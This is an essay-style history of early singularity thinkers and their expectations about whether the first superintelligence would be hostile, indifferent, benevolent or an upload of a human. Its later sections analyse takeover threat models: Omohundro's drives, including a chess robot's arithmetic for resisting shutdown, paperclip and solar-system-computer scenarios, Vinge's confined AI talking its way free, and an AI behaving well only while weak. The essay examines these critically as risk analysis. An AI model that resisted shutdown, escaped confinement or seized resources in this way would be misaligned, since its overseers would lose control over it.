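# Early expectations about the values of the first advanced AI: indifferent machines, hostile machines or human uploads

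## Who were the early singularity thinkers, and what kinds of mind did they imagine?

The singularity debate was about what would happen once there were minds smarter than any human. It ran from the 1960s to the early 2010s, mostly outside university departments. The small group of participants included a wartime codebreaker, science-fiction writers, one or two roboticists, economists, philosophers and many programmers. They called such a mind a superintelligence, meaning one that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Most of them thought one would probably arrive within a lifetime. They disagreed about what it would care about, partly because they pictured different kinds of mind. Some imagined a program that engineers write or train, others a working copy of a person's brain, and others a human enhanced by technology.

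*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gives the founding argument in three sentences. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, causing an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention humans need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

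Good thought the intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his premises don't justify that certainty. An explosion happens only if the designer gets smarter at least as fast as improvements get harder to find. Good supported this with little more than a guess that, once somebody could build a machine of ordinary human ability, twice the money would buy an ultraintelligent one.

Good's proviso assumes a machine already willing to help, since the machine itself is to tell people how to control it, and he did not explain how to get one. He had treated the problem more lightly three years earlier in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good 1962), where he wrote that machines with the proper "motivation" could give useful political and economic advice. He answered the objection that a machine without pleasure or pain has no motives by saying that a homing missile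 behaves as if it had some, and that perhaps machines could feel pleasure and pain after all. He thought a selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement, but that people could then let it improve itself, for example by growing larger. He wanted there eventually to be a single such machine, under the United Nations, and supposed that if America and Russia each built one, the two would decide to join up.

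Good's 1965 paper is more mixed in tone. It opens by stating that human survival depends on building the machine early. A few pages later, Good takes an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world and suggests a million times that for the machine, but remarks that "the sign is uncertain", since the human race might become redundant. He also moved his forecast back. In the 1962 essay he guesses 1978, while in the 1965 paper he calls it more probable than not that someone will build the machine within the twentieth century.

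The lasting name, the Singularity, came later, from Vinge (1993), *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. Vernor Vinge taught at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. His bibliography, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, lists a January 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* as his first attempt at the subject in print. The 1993 paper describes the Singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". At this point, minds smarter than humans drive progress, and forecasts based on human experience fail. The smarter minds are essential to the definition. Vinge knew that the mathematician John von Neumann had spoken of an approaching "singularity" in the 1950s, but thought von Neumann had meant very fast ordinary progress.

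Vinge expected the models to fail because minds could become much faster at solving problems. Natural selection tests a solution by letting animals live or die with it. Humans can run the test in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such tests much faster still would be about as far beyond us as we are beyond other animals, and it could make its own successors in even less time.

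He listed four ways to get there:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that, together with their users, "wake up" as a single entity;
- interfaces between computers and people so close that the users count as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

The first three depend on hardware, and Vinge based his dates on its steady improvement. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific dates because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that enthusiasts had been promising this for thirty years, and Vinge did not want to hide behind a moving "thirty years from now". He also described how he might be wrong. At a 1992 workshop, most participants thought hardware would equal the brain in ten to forty years, but a minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing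 than people generally believed. If so, the machines of the day might be ten orders of magnitude less powerful than the brain. In that case, Vinge thought, the hardware curves might flatten in the early 2000s and there might never be a Singularity.

Only the first of Vinge's four routes is an AI project in the usual sense. He called the routes through networks and interfaces intelligence amplification, which means raising human intelligence instead of building a separate machine mind. Other writers also apply the term to the biological route. Vinge thought amplification was very likely easier than building AI, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. He thought that even in 1993, a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test.

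### How to make an upload

The four routes leave out uploads, the kind of mind on which many later hopes rested. An upload, or whole brain emulation, is a working computer model of a particular human brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec had written about the idea in the 1980s, and Platt had put it in a novel. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) gives the clearest early account of what it would involve. Robin Hanson, later an economist at George Mason University, had by then spent nine years in AI research and had the impression that designing intelligence from scratch might be one of the hardest tasks there is.

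Hanson described how to copy a brain into a computer. Neuroscientists would pick some unit of the brain, perhaps a synapse, a cell or a cluster of cells, that has a limited number of internal states and a limited number of ways to affect its neighbours. For each kind of unit, they would find a rule that gives its next state from its present state and the signals reaching it. They would then take apart one real brain, record every unit, its state and its connections, and use the rules and the record to run a simulation. If each rule is good enough, Hanson argued, the simulation will respond to a given input with the same sort of output as the original brain, though it need not match every detail. It will also need something like eyes and fingers, since a mind with no connection to the world would probably go mad.

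Hanson compared uploading a person to porting software, which means moving a program to a new kind of machine. A programmer can port a program without knowing how it works, so long as they understand the language it is written in. Similarly, one could run a person on a computer without knowing how memory or judgement works at any level above the brain's small units. Nobody would need to know what the person believes or wants either, because all of that should be copied along with the wiring.

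That "should" depends on the unit models being good enough. Hanson thought it plausible that such models exist, because ordinary physics and biochemistry are finite and local and brain states are stable against small disturbances, though he granted that they may be hard to find. He also expected some brain models to be almost right but still fail, such as one that gets the hormonal regulation of emotion wrong and becomes suicidal. He left open whether an upload would feel anything, but observed that it would have to act as if it did.

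The opposite of an upload is a designed AI, one that programmers build or train without copying a brain. Hanson likened designing an AI to rewriting the software from scratch, which requires the understanding that porting does without. The comparison is helpful but it leaves something out, and Good had described the missing case thirty years earlier. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a very large artificial neural network, and he expected its instructors to teach it much as one teaches a child, by positive and negative reinforcement. It would learn the meanings of words for itself, so its designers would not have to solve all the problems of semantics first. Such builders understand the learning procedure and may understand very little of what comes out of it. The usual name for a machine like Good's, which borrows some of the brain's mechanisms without copying any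 one person's brain, is neuromorphic AI. It resembles an upload in its parts, but it has no human original from which to take its wants. (Good did consider simulating every neuron of a brain. At ten dollars a neuron he put the bill at a hundred billion dollars, and he doubted that anyone would raise more than about £100 million.)

Vinge called a human-level mind that merely runs very fast "weakly" superhuman, and kept "strong superhumanity" for a mind different in kind. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at enormous speed for a thousand years, would produce any human insight. By this distinction, an upload on a fast computer is only weakly superhuman, at least until someone alters it.

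### The people and the places

Much of the early discussion took place on the Extropians mailing list, run by a group of technological optimists whose magazine, *Extropy*, first printed Hanson's article. Around 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, started a second list called SL4 (short for "shock level four", the top of a scale of how strange a future one can contemplate calmly). In the same year he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, originally to speed up AI development. He soon came to think that a superintelligence might be dangerous, and the institute changed its focus. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues give its aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. The philosopher Nick Bostrom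 set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, which gave the subject a base in academia. From 2009 much of the discussion moved to LessWrong, a community blog that grew out of one where Hanson and Yudkowsky had both written.

The main writers, with the dates of the works that mattered most:

- 1965: Good on the intelligence explosion.
- 1988: Moravec's book *Mind Children*, on robots as humanity's heirs and on moving human minds into machines.
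- 1993: Vinge on the Singularity.
- 1994: Hanson on a world of uploads.
- 1998: Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, with a case for superhuman AI in the first third of the twenty-first century.
- 2001: Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, on how to give good goals to a seed AI, meaning an AI built to understand and improve its own program.
- 2005: Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, which brought the idea to a mass readership and put the date at 2045.
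- 2008: Steve Omohundro on the drives that almost any advanced AI would have; Anders Sandberg and Bostrom with a technical roadmap for whole brain emulation.
- 2010: the philosopher David Chalmers, with a long analysis of the arguments.
- 2014: Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

These people were not working independently, so any agreement between them is weaker evidence than it would be among strangers. Hanson thanks Vinge and Moravec for comments on drafts of his 1994 article. He also thanks Max More, the editor of *Extropy*, and Hal Finney and Nick Szabo, who both later became known for their work on digital money.

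### Forecast, hope and expected values

Readers can easily misread these writers if they confuse what each predicted would come first, what each wanted to come first, and what each thought the first such mind would value. Suppose a programmer in 2005 believes that designed AI is twenty years away and brain emulation fifty, but would trust a copy of some decent person more than anything a software team could write. This programmer predicts designed AI but hopes for uploads, and may well expect, without contradiction, that the first superintelligence will care nothing for people. Counting the supporters of uploading would therefore give the wrong answer about what the group predicted.

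Good predicted that advanced AI would be a neural network and wanted it soon, but he described its values only with the word "docile". Vinge wrote that the most one could ask for was "that humans themselves would become their own successors". Yet when he imagined AI's arrival, he described surprised researchers protesting that they had only been tweaking some parameters and that all their previous models had been catatonic. He did not estimate the likelihood of any of his four routes to superhuman intelligence. Hanson thought uploads were rather likely to come first if AI proved hard. He found the prospect exciting, though he expected competition among copies to change what uploads value.

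Five expectations about the first mind's values recur. It might be hostile and want to harm humans. It might be indifferent, with goals that take no account of human welfare, and do harm only as a side effect. It might be benevolent by nature, if high intelligence brings good values. It might be benevolent by design, because its builders managed to give it good values. Yudkowsky calls this last result Friendly AI, meaning an AI whose actions reliably benefit humans and do not harm them, however capable it becomes. He calls any other AI Unfriendly, including one that is merely indifferent. Finally, the first mind might inherit human values, as an upload would, and start out caring about whatever the person it was copied from cared about.

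Unlike the other four, inheritance specifies where a mind's values come from but not whether they are good. Some humans are cruel, and many others have never had much power to misuse. Vinge hoped humans would be their own successors, but he suspected that a creature built from scratch might be kinder than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon".

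## Did they expect machines to hate humans, or simply not to care?

Most of these writers did not expect machines to hate people. By about 2001, they worried instead about an indifferent AI, which might kill people because they were in its way or because it had a use for the matter in their bodies. The difference affects what anyone could do about the danger. People might spot a hostile machine by its resentment, or placate it by treating it well. Neither approach would work on an indifferent machine, because it has no resentment or grievance.

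### Rabbits, mosquitoes and a war over machines

Earlier writers were vaguer about motives and relied on comparisons with animals. Vinge complained that Good had not pursued the disturbing side of his idea. He wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of "rabbits or robins or chimpanzees". He thought human extinction was possible and might not be the scariest outcome, and he asked readers to consider the different ways people treat animals. He thought a world run by superhuman minds would still use minds of roughly human ability as parts of larger systems. Some might only process signals. Others might be very humanlike, but so single-minded that people in 1993 would have put them in a mental hospital.

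The comparison with rabbits shows a gap in power but little about motive. A farmer who ploughs up a warren doesn't usually hate rabbits. People keep some rabbits as pets, eat others and ignore most, so the comparison fits indifference at least as well as hostility, and it leaves room for kindness. Vinge did mention one hopeful idea, a "Meta-Golden Rule" that he remembered Good proposing in the 1960s, though he could never find the source. The rule was to treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. He admitted that most of his friends didn't believe in it, because it is so hard to say what the stronger party would gain.

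Hugo de Garis, who led research groups that built "artificial brains" in Japan and then in Utah, made the most violent forecast in the debate. *The Artilect War* (2001) predicts that billions of people will die in a war between humans over whether to build artilects, even if the artilects themselves do nothing. An artilect, short for "artificial intellect", is a machine trillions of trillions of times more capable than a person. De Garis had been writing about the subject since 1989, the date of the essay he published as *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990). In his forecast, Cosmists want to build artilects and regard doing so almost as a religion, while Terrans want to stop them because an artilect might exterminate humanity. The Terrans would lose if they waited until artilects existed, so they first attack the Cosmists and the "Cyborgs", who are adding artilect parts to their own brains.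 The Cosmists have read the Terrans' arguments and have weapons ready.

In a 2008 paper with the same title, de Garis got the figure of billions by extending a curve through three conflicts: about 1 million deaths in the Napoleonic wars, 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second. Three wars are very little data for a forecast a century ahead. His other evidence was a vote he held at the end of his talks. He had expected about one listener in ten to side with the Cosmists, but audiences split roughly evenly. The votes are poor evidence that anyone would kill over the question, because people who attend a lecture on godlike machines are not representative of the public, and raising a hand doesn't commit them to anything.

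De Garis argued only that nobody could be sure artilects wouldn't be hostile. They might decide "for whatever reason" that humans are a pest, or human survival might be "a matter of supreme indifference to them". He compared this to swatting a mosquito and to treading on ants during a walk in the forest. A person swats a mosquito because it threatens their comfort, while the walker may not know the ants are there, but neither of them hates insects. De Garis also allowed that artilects might leave the planet. Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, a mailing-list post about an interview with de Garis, noted that Moravec had similarly suggested that AIs out in space might leave the Earth alone for some time.

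De Garis had no theory of what would determine a machine's goals. He expected engineers to breed artilects with genetic algorithms, which copy and vary programs and keep the ones that do best, and he thought the results would be too complex to predict. He feared artilects but also hoped they would be built. "Deep down, I'm a Cosmist", he wrote, and he justified continuing to build artificial brains by saying the dangerous stage was decades away.

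### Why hatred would not appear by accident

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, tried to supply the missing theory. He started from the idea that people misjudge non-human minds because they evolved to guess what other minds will do when the only intelligent minds around were human.

Yudkowsky's main example is a person who punches an AI in the nose. A human who is punched makes a fist before thinking. An AI with no experience of people might conclude only that it had better not stand there next time, and a slightly more experienced one might ask whether the punch was necessary for some reason. Before it could invent hitting back, the AI would have to work out that the punch was deliberate and aimed at "the AI" rather than at its nose. It would also have to know that people are less likely to hit someone who hits back, and judge that the gain was worth the trouble. He made the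 same point with an AI that manages a city's traffic and needs 512 gigabytes of memory. If somebody who hates the AI pulls out one gigabyte, it can see that congestion will get worse, but it has no obvious reason to see a personal attack.

Humans skip this reasoning because natural selection built the conclusion into their reflexes before any animal could reason about it. Yudkowsky called such a trait a complex functional adaptation, meaning one with many parts that must work together. He wrote that such adaptations don't appear in program code by chance, and he applied this to resentment, the urge to rebel and selfishness. Human goals centre on the person who has them because selection acted mainly on competing individuals. He therefore described a self-centred set of goals as "something that's added to a mind, not something that's taken away". An AI without one would have no personal interests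 to give up, unlike a saint, who had them and gave them up.

Yudkowsky explained self-serving beliefs with a story about four equally able people who want to be chief of their tribe, twenty thousand years ago. The first says openly that he wants the perks, so nobody has a reason to back him. The second wants to serve the tribe but says, accurately, that she would do about as well as anyone else, so nobody has a reason to prefer her. The third wants the perks and lies about being the best, but her neighbours are good at catching liars. The fourth wins because he sincerely wants to serve the tribe and sincerely, but wrongly, believes he would do far better than the others. Over many generations, contests like this favour people who honestly overrate themselves. An AI has no such ancestry, and Yudkowsky thought it as likely to distort its beliefs in favour of "an arbitrarily selected tadpole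 in some puddle" as in favour of itself.

De Garis proposed that engineers evolve their AIs. Yudkowsky argued that artificial evolution would produce human vices only if it recreated the pressures that produced them in humans. For self-serving beliefs, these would include rivals who can cooperate or compete, the chance to lie, and something like a face that reveals its owner's beliefs. A genetic algorithm that scores programs on test puzzles has none of these. The argument is weaker against a project that makes AIs fight one another for survival, as an army might. Yudkowsky said that deliberately building such an environment would be enormously reckless, but that he could not honestly say nobody would do it.

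Yudkowsky also granted an exception after his tadpole example. Faults that make an AI value part of itself may be more common than other kinds, because a fault in an AI is more likely to affect something inside the AI than a tadpole. The usual example is "wireheading", named after rats that had electrodes in their pleasure centres and gave up food to keep pressing a button. A wireheaded AI values the internal signal meant to indicate success and stops caring about the success itself. Yudkowsky thought this fault was no more likely to take hold than one that made the AI value a random quark, because an AI looking ahead would judge the change by its present goals and see it as damage. That seems right if the AI had sound goals beforehand. If its builders made the signal its goal from the start, it would have no earlier goal by which to recognise the mistake.

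In a footnote to the punching story, Yudkowsky conceded that a fairly stupid AI could get the idea of punching back from human literature. It might equally well go for the attacker's throat, or start crying and complain that it was no longer loved. His argument is about motives appearing from nothing, so it doesn't show that a machine that learned by imitating people would lack their motives.

The argument rules out spontaneous kindness as well as spontaneous hatred. *A Primer On Risks From AI* points out that altruism and compassion also evolved, so an AI designed from scratch has no reason to have them unless somebody puts them in. In 2001 Yudkowsky treated the absence of selfishness mostly as good news. He called it the foundation stone of Friendly AI, because designers could give an AI concern for people without having to suppress contrary instincts. But if they left out that concern,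 nothing else would replace it. In his example, a traffic controller might start running over pedestrians to raise average speeds. It would not be a fanatic, he wrote, only "an ordinary, everyday traffic controller to whom it has never occurred" that this is bad.

Five years later, the warning had become the main point of Yudkowsky (2006), a draft chapter for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He asked readers to picture a map of all possible minds, with humanity as a tiny circle in one corner. An AI could be anywhere on the rest of the map. It need not love or hate you, he wrote, but it could find another use for the atoms in your body. The map is a good reason not to assume that an AI will resemble a person. It doesn't show how likely each kind of mind is, because engineers don't choose one at random. They try to build something they want, and how often they would fail is a separate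 dispute, in which Yudkowsky was among the pessimists.

### How an AI with no malice could kill everyone

Bostrom (2002) illustrated the danger in *Existential Risks* with a story in which people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem. It converts the whole solar system into one enormous computer to find the answer, killing the person who asked. (Yudkowsky's 2001 book has almost the same story, with the Riemann hypothesis as the problem.) Bostrom blamed the designers for promoting a subgoal to a supergoal. Finding the answer was the machine's only goal, but the person wanted it as a means to something else, perhaps a publication or a better bridge, and would not have given their life for it.

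The best-known example of an indifferent machine comes from Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible converts the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories, and resists any attempt to change its goal. Bostrom chose a silly goal to show that high intelligence doesn't require a sensible one. He also wrote there that humans are rarely willing slaves, but that a superintelligence could have serving humanity as its top goal and no desire to "liberate" itself.

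Bostrom described both disasters as risks rather than predicting them. In the 2002 paper he lists ways intelligent life might suddenly go extinct, in rough order of probability, and places a badly programmed superintelligence fourth, after misused nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living. In the 2003 paper the paperclips result from a well-meaning team making "a big mistake". Bostrom concludes there that people should build superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, because it could help with the other risks.

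Why would a calculator and a paperclip maker end up doing the same thing? The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the fullest early answer in a paper for a conference on general AI in Memphis in March 2008. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AIs of almost any design will share certain "drives", by which he meant tendencies that are present "unless explicitly counteracted". In the accompanying talk, which he posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he used a robot whose only goal is to play chess:

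- It will try to improve itself, since a better algorithm helps in every later game.
- It will protect its goal, since a version of itself that preferred draughts would play less chess.
- It will protect itself, since a robot that is off plays no chess at all.
- It will gather space, time, energy and matter, since almost any goal is easier to reach with more of them.

Such a robot would behave, he said, "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

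Omohundro based this on a result from economics. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will pay for one trip after another and end up where it began. According to the expected utility theorem, an agent that avoids every such trap behaves as if it gives each outcome a number, its utility, and picks the action with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. Omohundro thought an AI able to rewrite itself would look for such traps in its own preferences and remove them.

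Suppose a robot's utility is the number of games it wins, and it expects to win w more games if it stays on and none if someone turns it off. An action that reduces the chance of a shutdown by p but gives up c games is worth taking whenever p × w is greater than c. If the robot expects to win another thousand games, it should give up as many as ten of them to reduce the risk by one percentage point. The calculation leaves out the person reaching for the switch, so the robot will not hesitate for their sake, but it has no wish to hurt them either.

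Vinge held that forecasts fail beyond the Singularity, and Omohundro's argument partly avoids this problem. A beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can predict who will win without being able to predict the moves. Similarly, someone who can't predict what a superintelligence will do next might still expect it to keep itself running.

An AI like this could look like an enemy to anyone who tried to stop it, and could even come to value revenge. Yudkowsky had argued that an AI would retaliate only when doing so served some other goal, because it could think quickly enough to decide each case separately and a reflex would sometimes misfire. Carl Shulman, a co-author of Yudkowsky's, found a case where this flexibility is a disadvantage. A threat works only if others believe it. Once the damage is done, punishing the offender often does the punisher more harm than good, so a purely calculating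 agent won't retaliate, and its rivals know that. An agent can make its threat believable by rewriting its goals to value revenge for its own sake and letting its rivals read the new goals. Omohundro accepted this as an exception to the rule that AIs will preserve their goals. The exception depends on rivals who can inspect the AI's goals and harm it, so it fits a world with several powerful AIs better than a single AI facing humans.

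### Would the goal have to be open-ended?

In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro recalled people at his lectures standing up, red in the face and shouting, over this argument, which he said his nine-year-old nephew could explain to his friends. Some of the objections are stronger than he suggested.

One objection to Omohundro's argument is that chess programs don't try to protect themselves or acquire resources. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a post on the blog of a research project at Utrecht University, objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the space of positions it searches, which doesn't include unplugging the computer or seizing a power station. This is correct about ordinary chess programs, however strong they become, but Omohundro was describing a machine that can predict the effects of its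 actions in the world, including the effects on itself. Bostrom had allowed in 2003 that a superintelligence able to think only about a restricted set of problems might be feasible. So Omohundro's argument applies to systems that make plans about the real world, not to every clever program.

Even a planner in the real world might have a modest goal. The robot in Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later text on Omohundro's site, is rewarded for winning as many games as possible. Suppose its only goal were to win one game this afternoon. Then w in the calculation above could never be more than one, and by evening it would be zero, so the robot would have no reason to resist the switch. Some goals reverse the drives. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI that aims to use as few resources as possible, and one that aims to be as unintelligent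 as possible.

Bostrom replied in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that a goal can sound limited and still have no stopping point. Suppose an AI must make exactly a million paperclips. After making them it can't be completely certain that it counted correctly, so it builds better instruments to check, and then more to check those. He called this "infrastructure profusion", one of three kinds of "malignant" failure that John Danaher describes in a summary of the book for IEET, an institute for technology ethics. The problem arises when an AI must maximise its chance of success, because it can usually do something more to raise that chance a little. A designer could tell the AI to stop at a 99 per cent chance and to spend no more than a fixed budget. Omohundro could accept that, since he defined drives as tendencies that appear unless someone counteracts them. The disagreement is then about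 whether designers would remember to set such limits and could make them hold. Omohundro doubted that they could make them hold, saying that a sufficiently intelligent system would treat any barrier between it and its goal as a problem to solve. But he did not show that an AI would want to get round a limit that was part of the goal itself.

The theorem also supports less than Omohundro wanted. It implies that an agent no one can exploit behaves as if it maximises some utility function, but it doesn't restrict which one. An agent that prefers to be off can be perfectly consistent, and so can one that cares only about carrying out its current instruction. To conclude that an agent will seek matter and energy, one must also assume that it cares about the state of the world far into the future, and that more of what it wants is always better. Omohundro's claim that "almost all goals" lead to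 the drives therefore depends on a view about which goals AIs are likely to have. His examples make the claim plausible for one large class of goals, but they can't show how often builders would choose from that class.

Humans are the obvious counterexample, because they are intelligent, yet most of them don't gather resources without limit or pursue one aim all their lives. Bostrom granted in 2003 that his reasoning about fixed goals need not apply to humans, who have many competing drives and often no identifiable top goal. A superintelligence might be structured differently, and he recommended building one with an explicit top goal, because an AI that started out friendly would have no reason to change. That design would protect whatever goal the team chose, so if the team got the goal wrong, the AI would defend the mistake.

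### Would the AI need decisive power?

Bostrom's calculator story applies only if the machine's intellectual advantage "gives it the power to do so". Without that power, an indifferent AI has good reasons to behave. In 2001 Yudkowsky wrote that cooperation makes sense for any intelligent agent among rough equals, even one that wants to build a 200-foot cheesecake or exterminate humanity. As long as others can hurt it or have things it needs, it does better by getting along with them. Indifference may therefore do little harm while power is evenly spread, but a weak AI's good behaviour is poor evidence of what it would do if it were strong. For an AI to stay loyal after loyalty stops benefiting it, its designers would have to give it goals that make it loyal.

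The case for expecting a large advantage rested mainly on speed. Bostrom thought the step from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days, and that the first superintelligence would quite possibly be "unrivalled". Vinge doubted that locking one up would help. He argued that if you were confined to your house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than you, then within a few years of your own time you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set you free. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had made a more modest point in 1960, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, which did not assume that machines would surpass human intelligence. If a machine acts much faster than its operators can understand what it is doing, their criticism may come too late to matter, just as a driver may see a wall too late to avoid hitting it.

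Vinge's prisoner is a good argument against relying on confinement, but escaping is easier than conquering the world. Thinking faster doesn't speed up chemical reactions or construction, and an AI that needed new physical technology would have to test it. In the 2006 chapter, Yudkowsky addressed this by supposing that a superintelligence could acquire molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) and would then not need robot armies. The difficulty then is how quickly it could acquire the nanotechnology.

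A large lead also depends on Good's intelligence explosion. Years later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky identified the key issue as the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further improvement an AI gets from using its intelligence to make itself smarter. He acknowledged that hardly anyone had tried to formalize Good's thesis. If the returns fall quickly, several AIs of similar ability might exist at once, along with governments and companies that use them, and none could take over the solar system unopposed.

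The sociologist Steve Fuller objected in a 2015 essay for IEET that the paperclip story is a bad starting point for thinking about such risks, because losing a substantial part of humanity is much more likely than losing everyone. If no single AI gets decisive power, this seems a fair criticism of the examples, though a disaster on that scale would still be among the worst in history. A balance of power among AIs would not necessarily protect people either. The AIs would have reason to respect one another's interests, but they would have reason to respect human interests only while humans had something to offer or could still harm them. In 2001 Yudkowsky considered a milder outcome, in which an AI that had been humanity's ally but was never Friendly "pensions us off" with one per cent of the galaxy and keeps the rest. He called that "a decent payoff", though less than people could have had.

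## Why did some expect machines to be good without special effort?

Several writers thought advanced AI would turn out well even if nobody worked hard on its values. Some believed a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is right and do it. Others regarded machines as humanity's children, expected people to merge with them, or thought behaving decently would be in the machines' own interest. They disagreed about what counted as a good outcome. Ray Kurzweil meant the health and happiness of people already alive. Moravec and the young Yudkowsky had a wider standard, by which the future could go well even if humans died out.

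### A superintelligence would work out what is right

Yudkowsky later did much to spread the fear of indifferent AI, but he at first expected superintelligences to be good. In November 1996, aged seventeen, he published a web page called "Staring into the Singularity". Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*, announced it to a mailing list and gave its "Interim Meaning Of Life" as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" Two weeks later Yudkowsky (1996), in *Re: Singularity-worship*, defended his claim that "the Powers", his name for superintelligences, "will be ethical".

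Yudkowsky's argument starts with somebody crossing a room to fetch a tissue, so that they can blow their nose and stop an itch. Checking such a chain of goals is useful because, if a tissue is already in reach, there is no need to cross the room. Yudkowsky thought a superintelligence would question all its goals in this way, down to the most basic. Humans get their basic goals from evolution or upbringing, and he thought nothing justified them. A superintelligence would therefore look for a goal that justified itself. Such a goal would not depend on who was looking, so every mind that found it would have the same reason to follow it. He warned against giving AIs fixed rules like Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics, which forbid robots to harm or disobey people, because the rules might get in the way.

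Yudkowsky concluded that the Powers "won't knock us off", but only because he believed human lives had an objective meaning that a superintelligence would recognise. If lives had no such meaning, he wrote, he didn't care, ethically speaking, whether people were "ground up for spare atoms".

Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, admitted that he had called the Powers (superintelligences) ethical without having the faintest idea what "ethical" meant. He now saw that their being ethical might not protect humans, because the ultimate good "could mean rendering down all of humanity for spare atoms". He thought human survival depended on whether superintelligences would need atoms and whether they would value humans. If they needed atoms and didn't value humans, "we're dead". He said he saw excellent arguments on both sides, and that they changed every month.

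Yudkowsky still thought a superintelligence would drop any arbitrary goal its programmers gave it, and he now had a better argument. An AI that improves itself will redesign its own mind many times. An arbitrary goal might disappear in any of these redesigns, and the AI would then have no reason to restore it. If such a goal has a 99 per cent chance of surviving each redesign, its chance of surviving three hundred is about 5 per cent. A goal with a sound justification would last longer, because the rest of the AI's knowledge would keep supporting it. He gave an 85 per cent chance that, at least for AIs humans could design, there is some point beyond which rational goals are certain to prevail over arbitrary ones.

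The argument assumes that the AI does nothing to protect its goals. Omohundro's chess robot would check each new version of itself for a love of chess before switching it on, which could bring the chance of that love surviving very close to 100 per cent. The argument also assumes that reason alone can supply goals. Yudkowsky considered the possibility that it can't, and gave a "moderate probability" to a superintelligence deciding that nothing has value and becoming inactive. But a mind can keep wanting something after finding that the want has no ultimate justification, as many people do who believe that life has no objective meaning.

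### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

If the ultimate good might require human extinction, why hurry towards it? Yudkowsky answered in 2008, in a series of blog posts about his own mistakes. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* he reconstructed his reasoning of 1997. Suppose that life has an objective meaning with probability p. If it has none, every outcome is worth zero. The expected value of an action is then

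p × (its value if life has a meaning) + (1 − p) × 0.

The second term is zero whatever anyone does, so it can't affect the choice, and people should act as though life has a meaning. Humans have failed to find that meaning, so they should build something clever enough to find it. The young Yudkowsky argued that anyone who objects that the machine could wipe out humanity must think either that this would be the right thing to do or that nothing is right, in which case building the machine isn't wrong either.

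Yudkowsky (1999) also wrote, in *Re: purpose of AIs*, that AI would end human history before that history got ugly, for example through a war fought with nanotechnology. He couldn't say what would come next, but he thought it was "probably better than sticking with human minds until we manage to blow ourselves up".

The zero in the formula was a mistake, because some people would prefer an AI not to kill them even if life had no objective meaning. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky recalled noticing this in 2000. He thought of Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute and would probably rather not die whether or not life had meaning. To Atkins, outcomes in the supposedly meaningless case were not all equal. Yudkowsky saw this as a small problem and began designing a fallback morality for the AI to use if it found no moral truth. To do that, he had to think for the first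 time about how a programmer could write any morality into an AI.

Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, but he didn't yet take the possibility of failure seriously. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he wrote that he fully changed his mind in late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 proposals and saw what they would have done. He had accepted that nanotechnology could destroy humanity, but had assumed that if the Singularity came, it would be too intelligent to go wrong. He now saw that "Nature was allowed to kill me", however good his reasons for taking the risk, and decided not to go ahead until he knew it was safe.

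Yudkowsky warned in 2008 that he didn't trust his memory of these arguments and couldn't bear to reread his old writings. The posts from 1996 and 1998 support his account of the main idea, though in 1998 he was more doubtful about what would happen to people than his later description of himself suggests.

One flaw he found was an unstated assumption that any mind that understands what humans mean by "right" must be compelled to act on it. An AI that wants paperclips might understand human ethics perfectly and use that knowledge only to predict who will try to stop it.

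### Does being rational make a mind moral?

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) applied to AI a centuries-old philosophical disagreement about whether values depend on reason. David Hume held that they don't, so even a highly intelligent and rational mind could want anything. Immanuel Kant held that some values are more rational than others, and that a fully rational being would be fully moral. If Kant was right, and if greater intelligence brings greater rationality, an intelligence explosion should also produce a "morality explosion".

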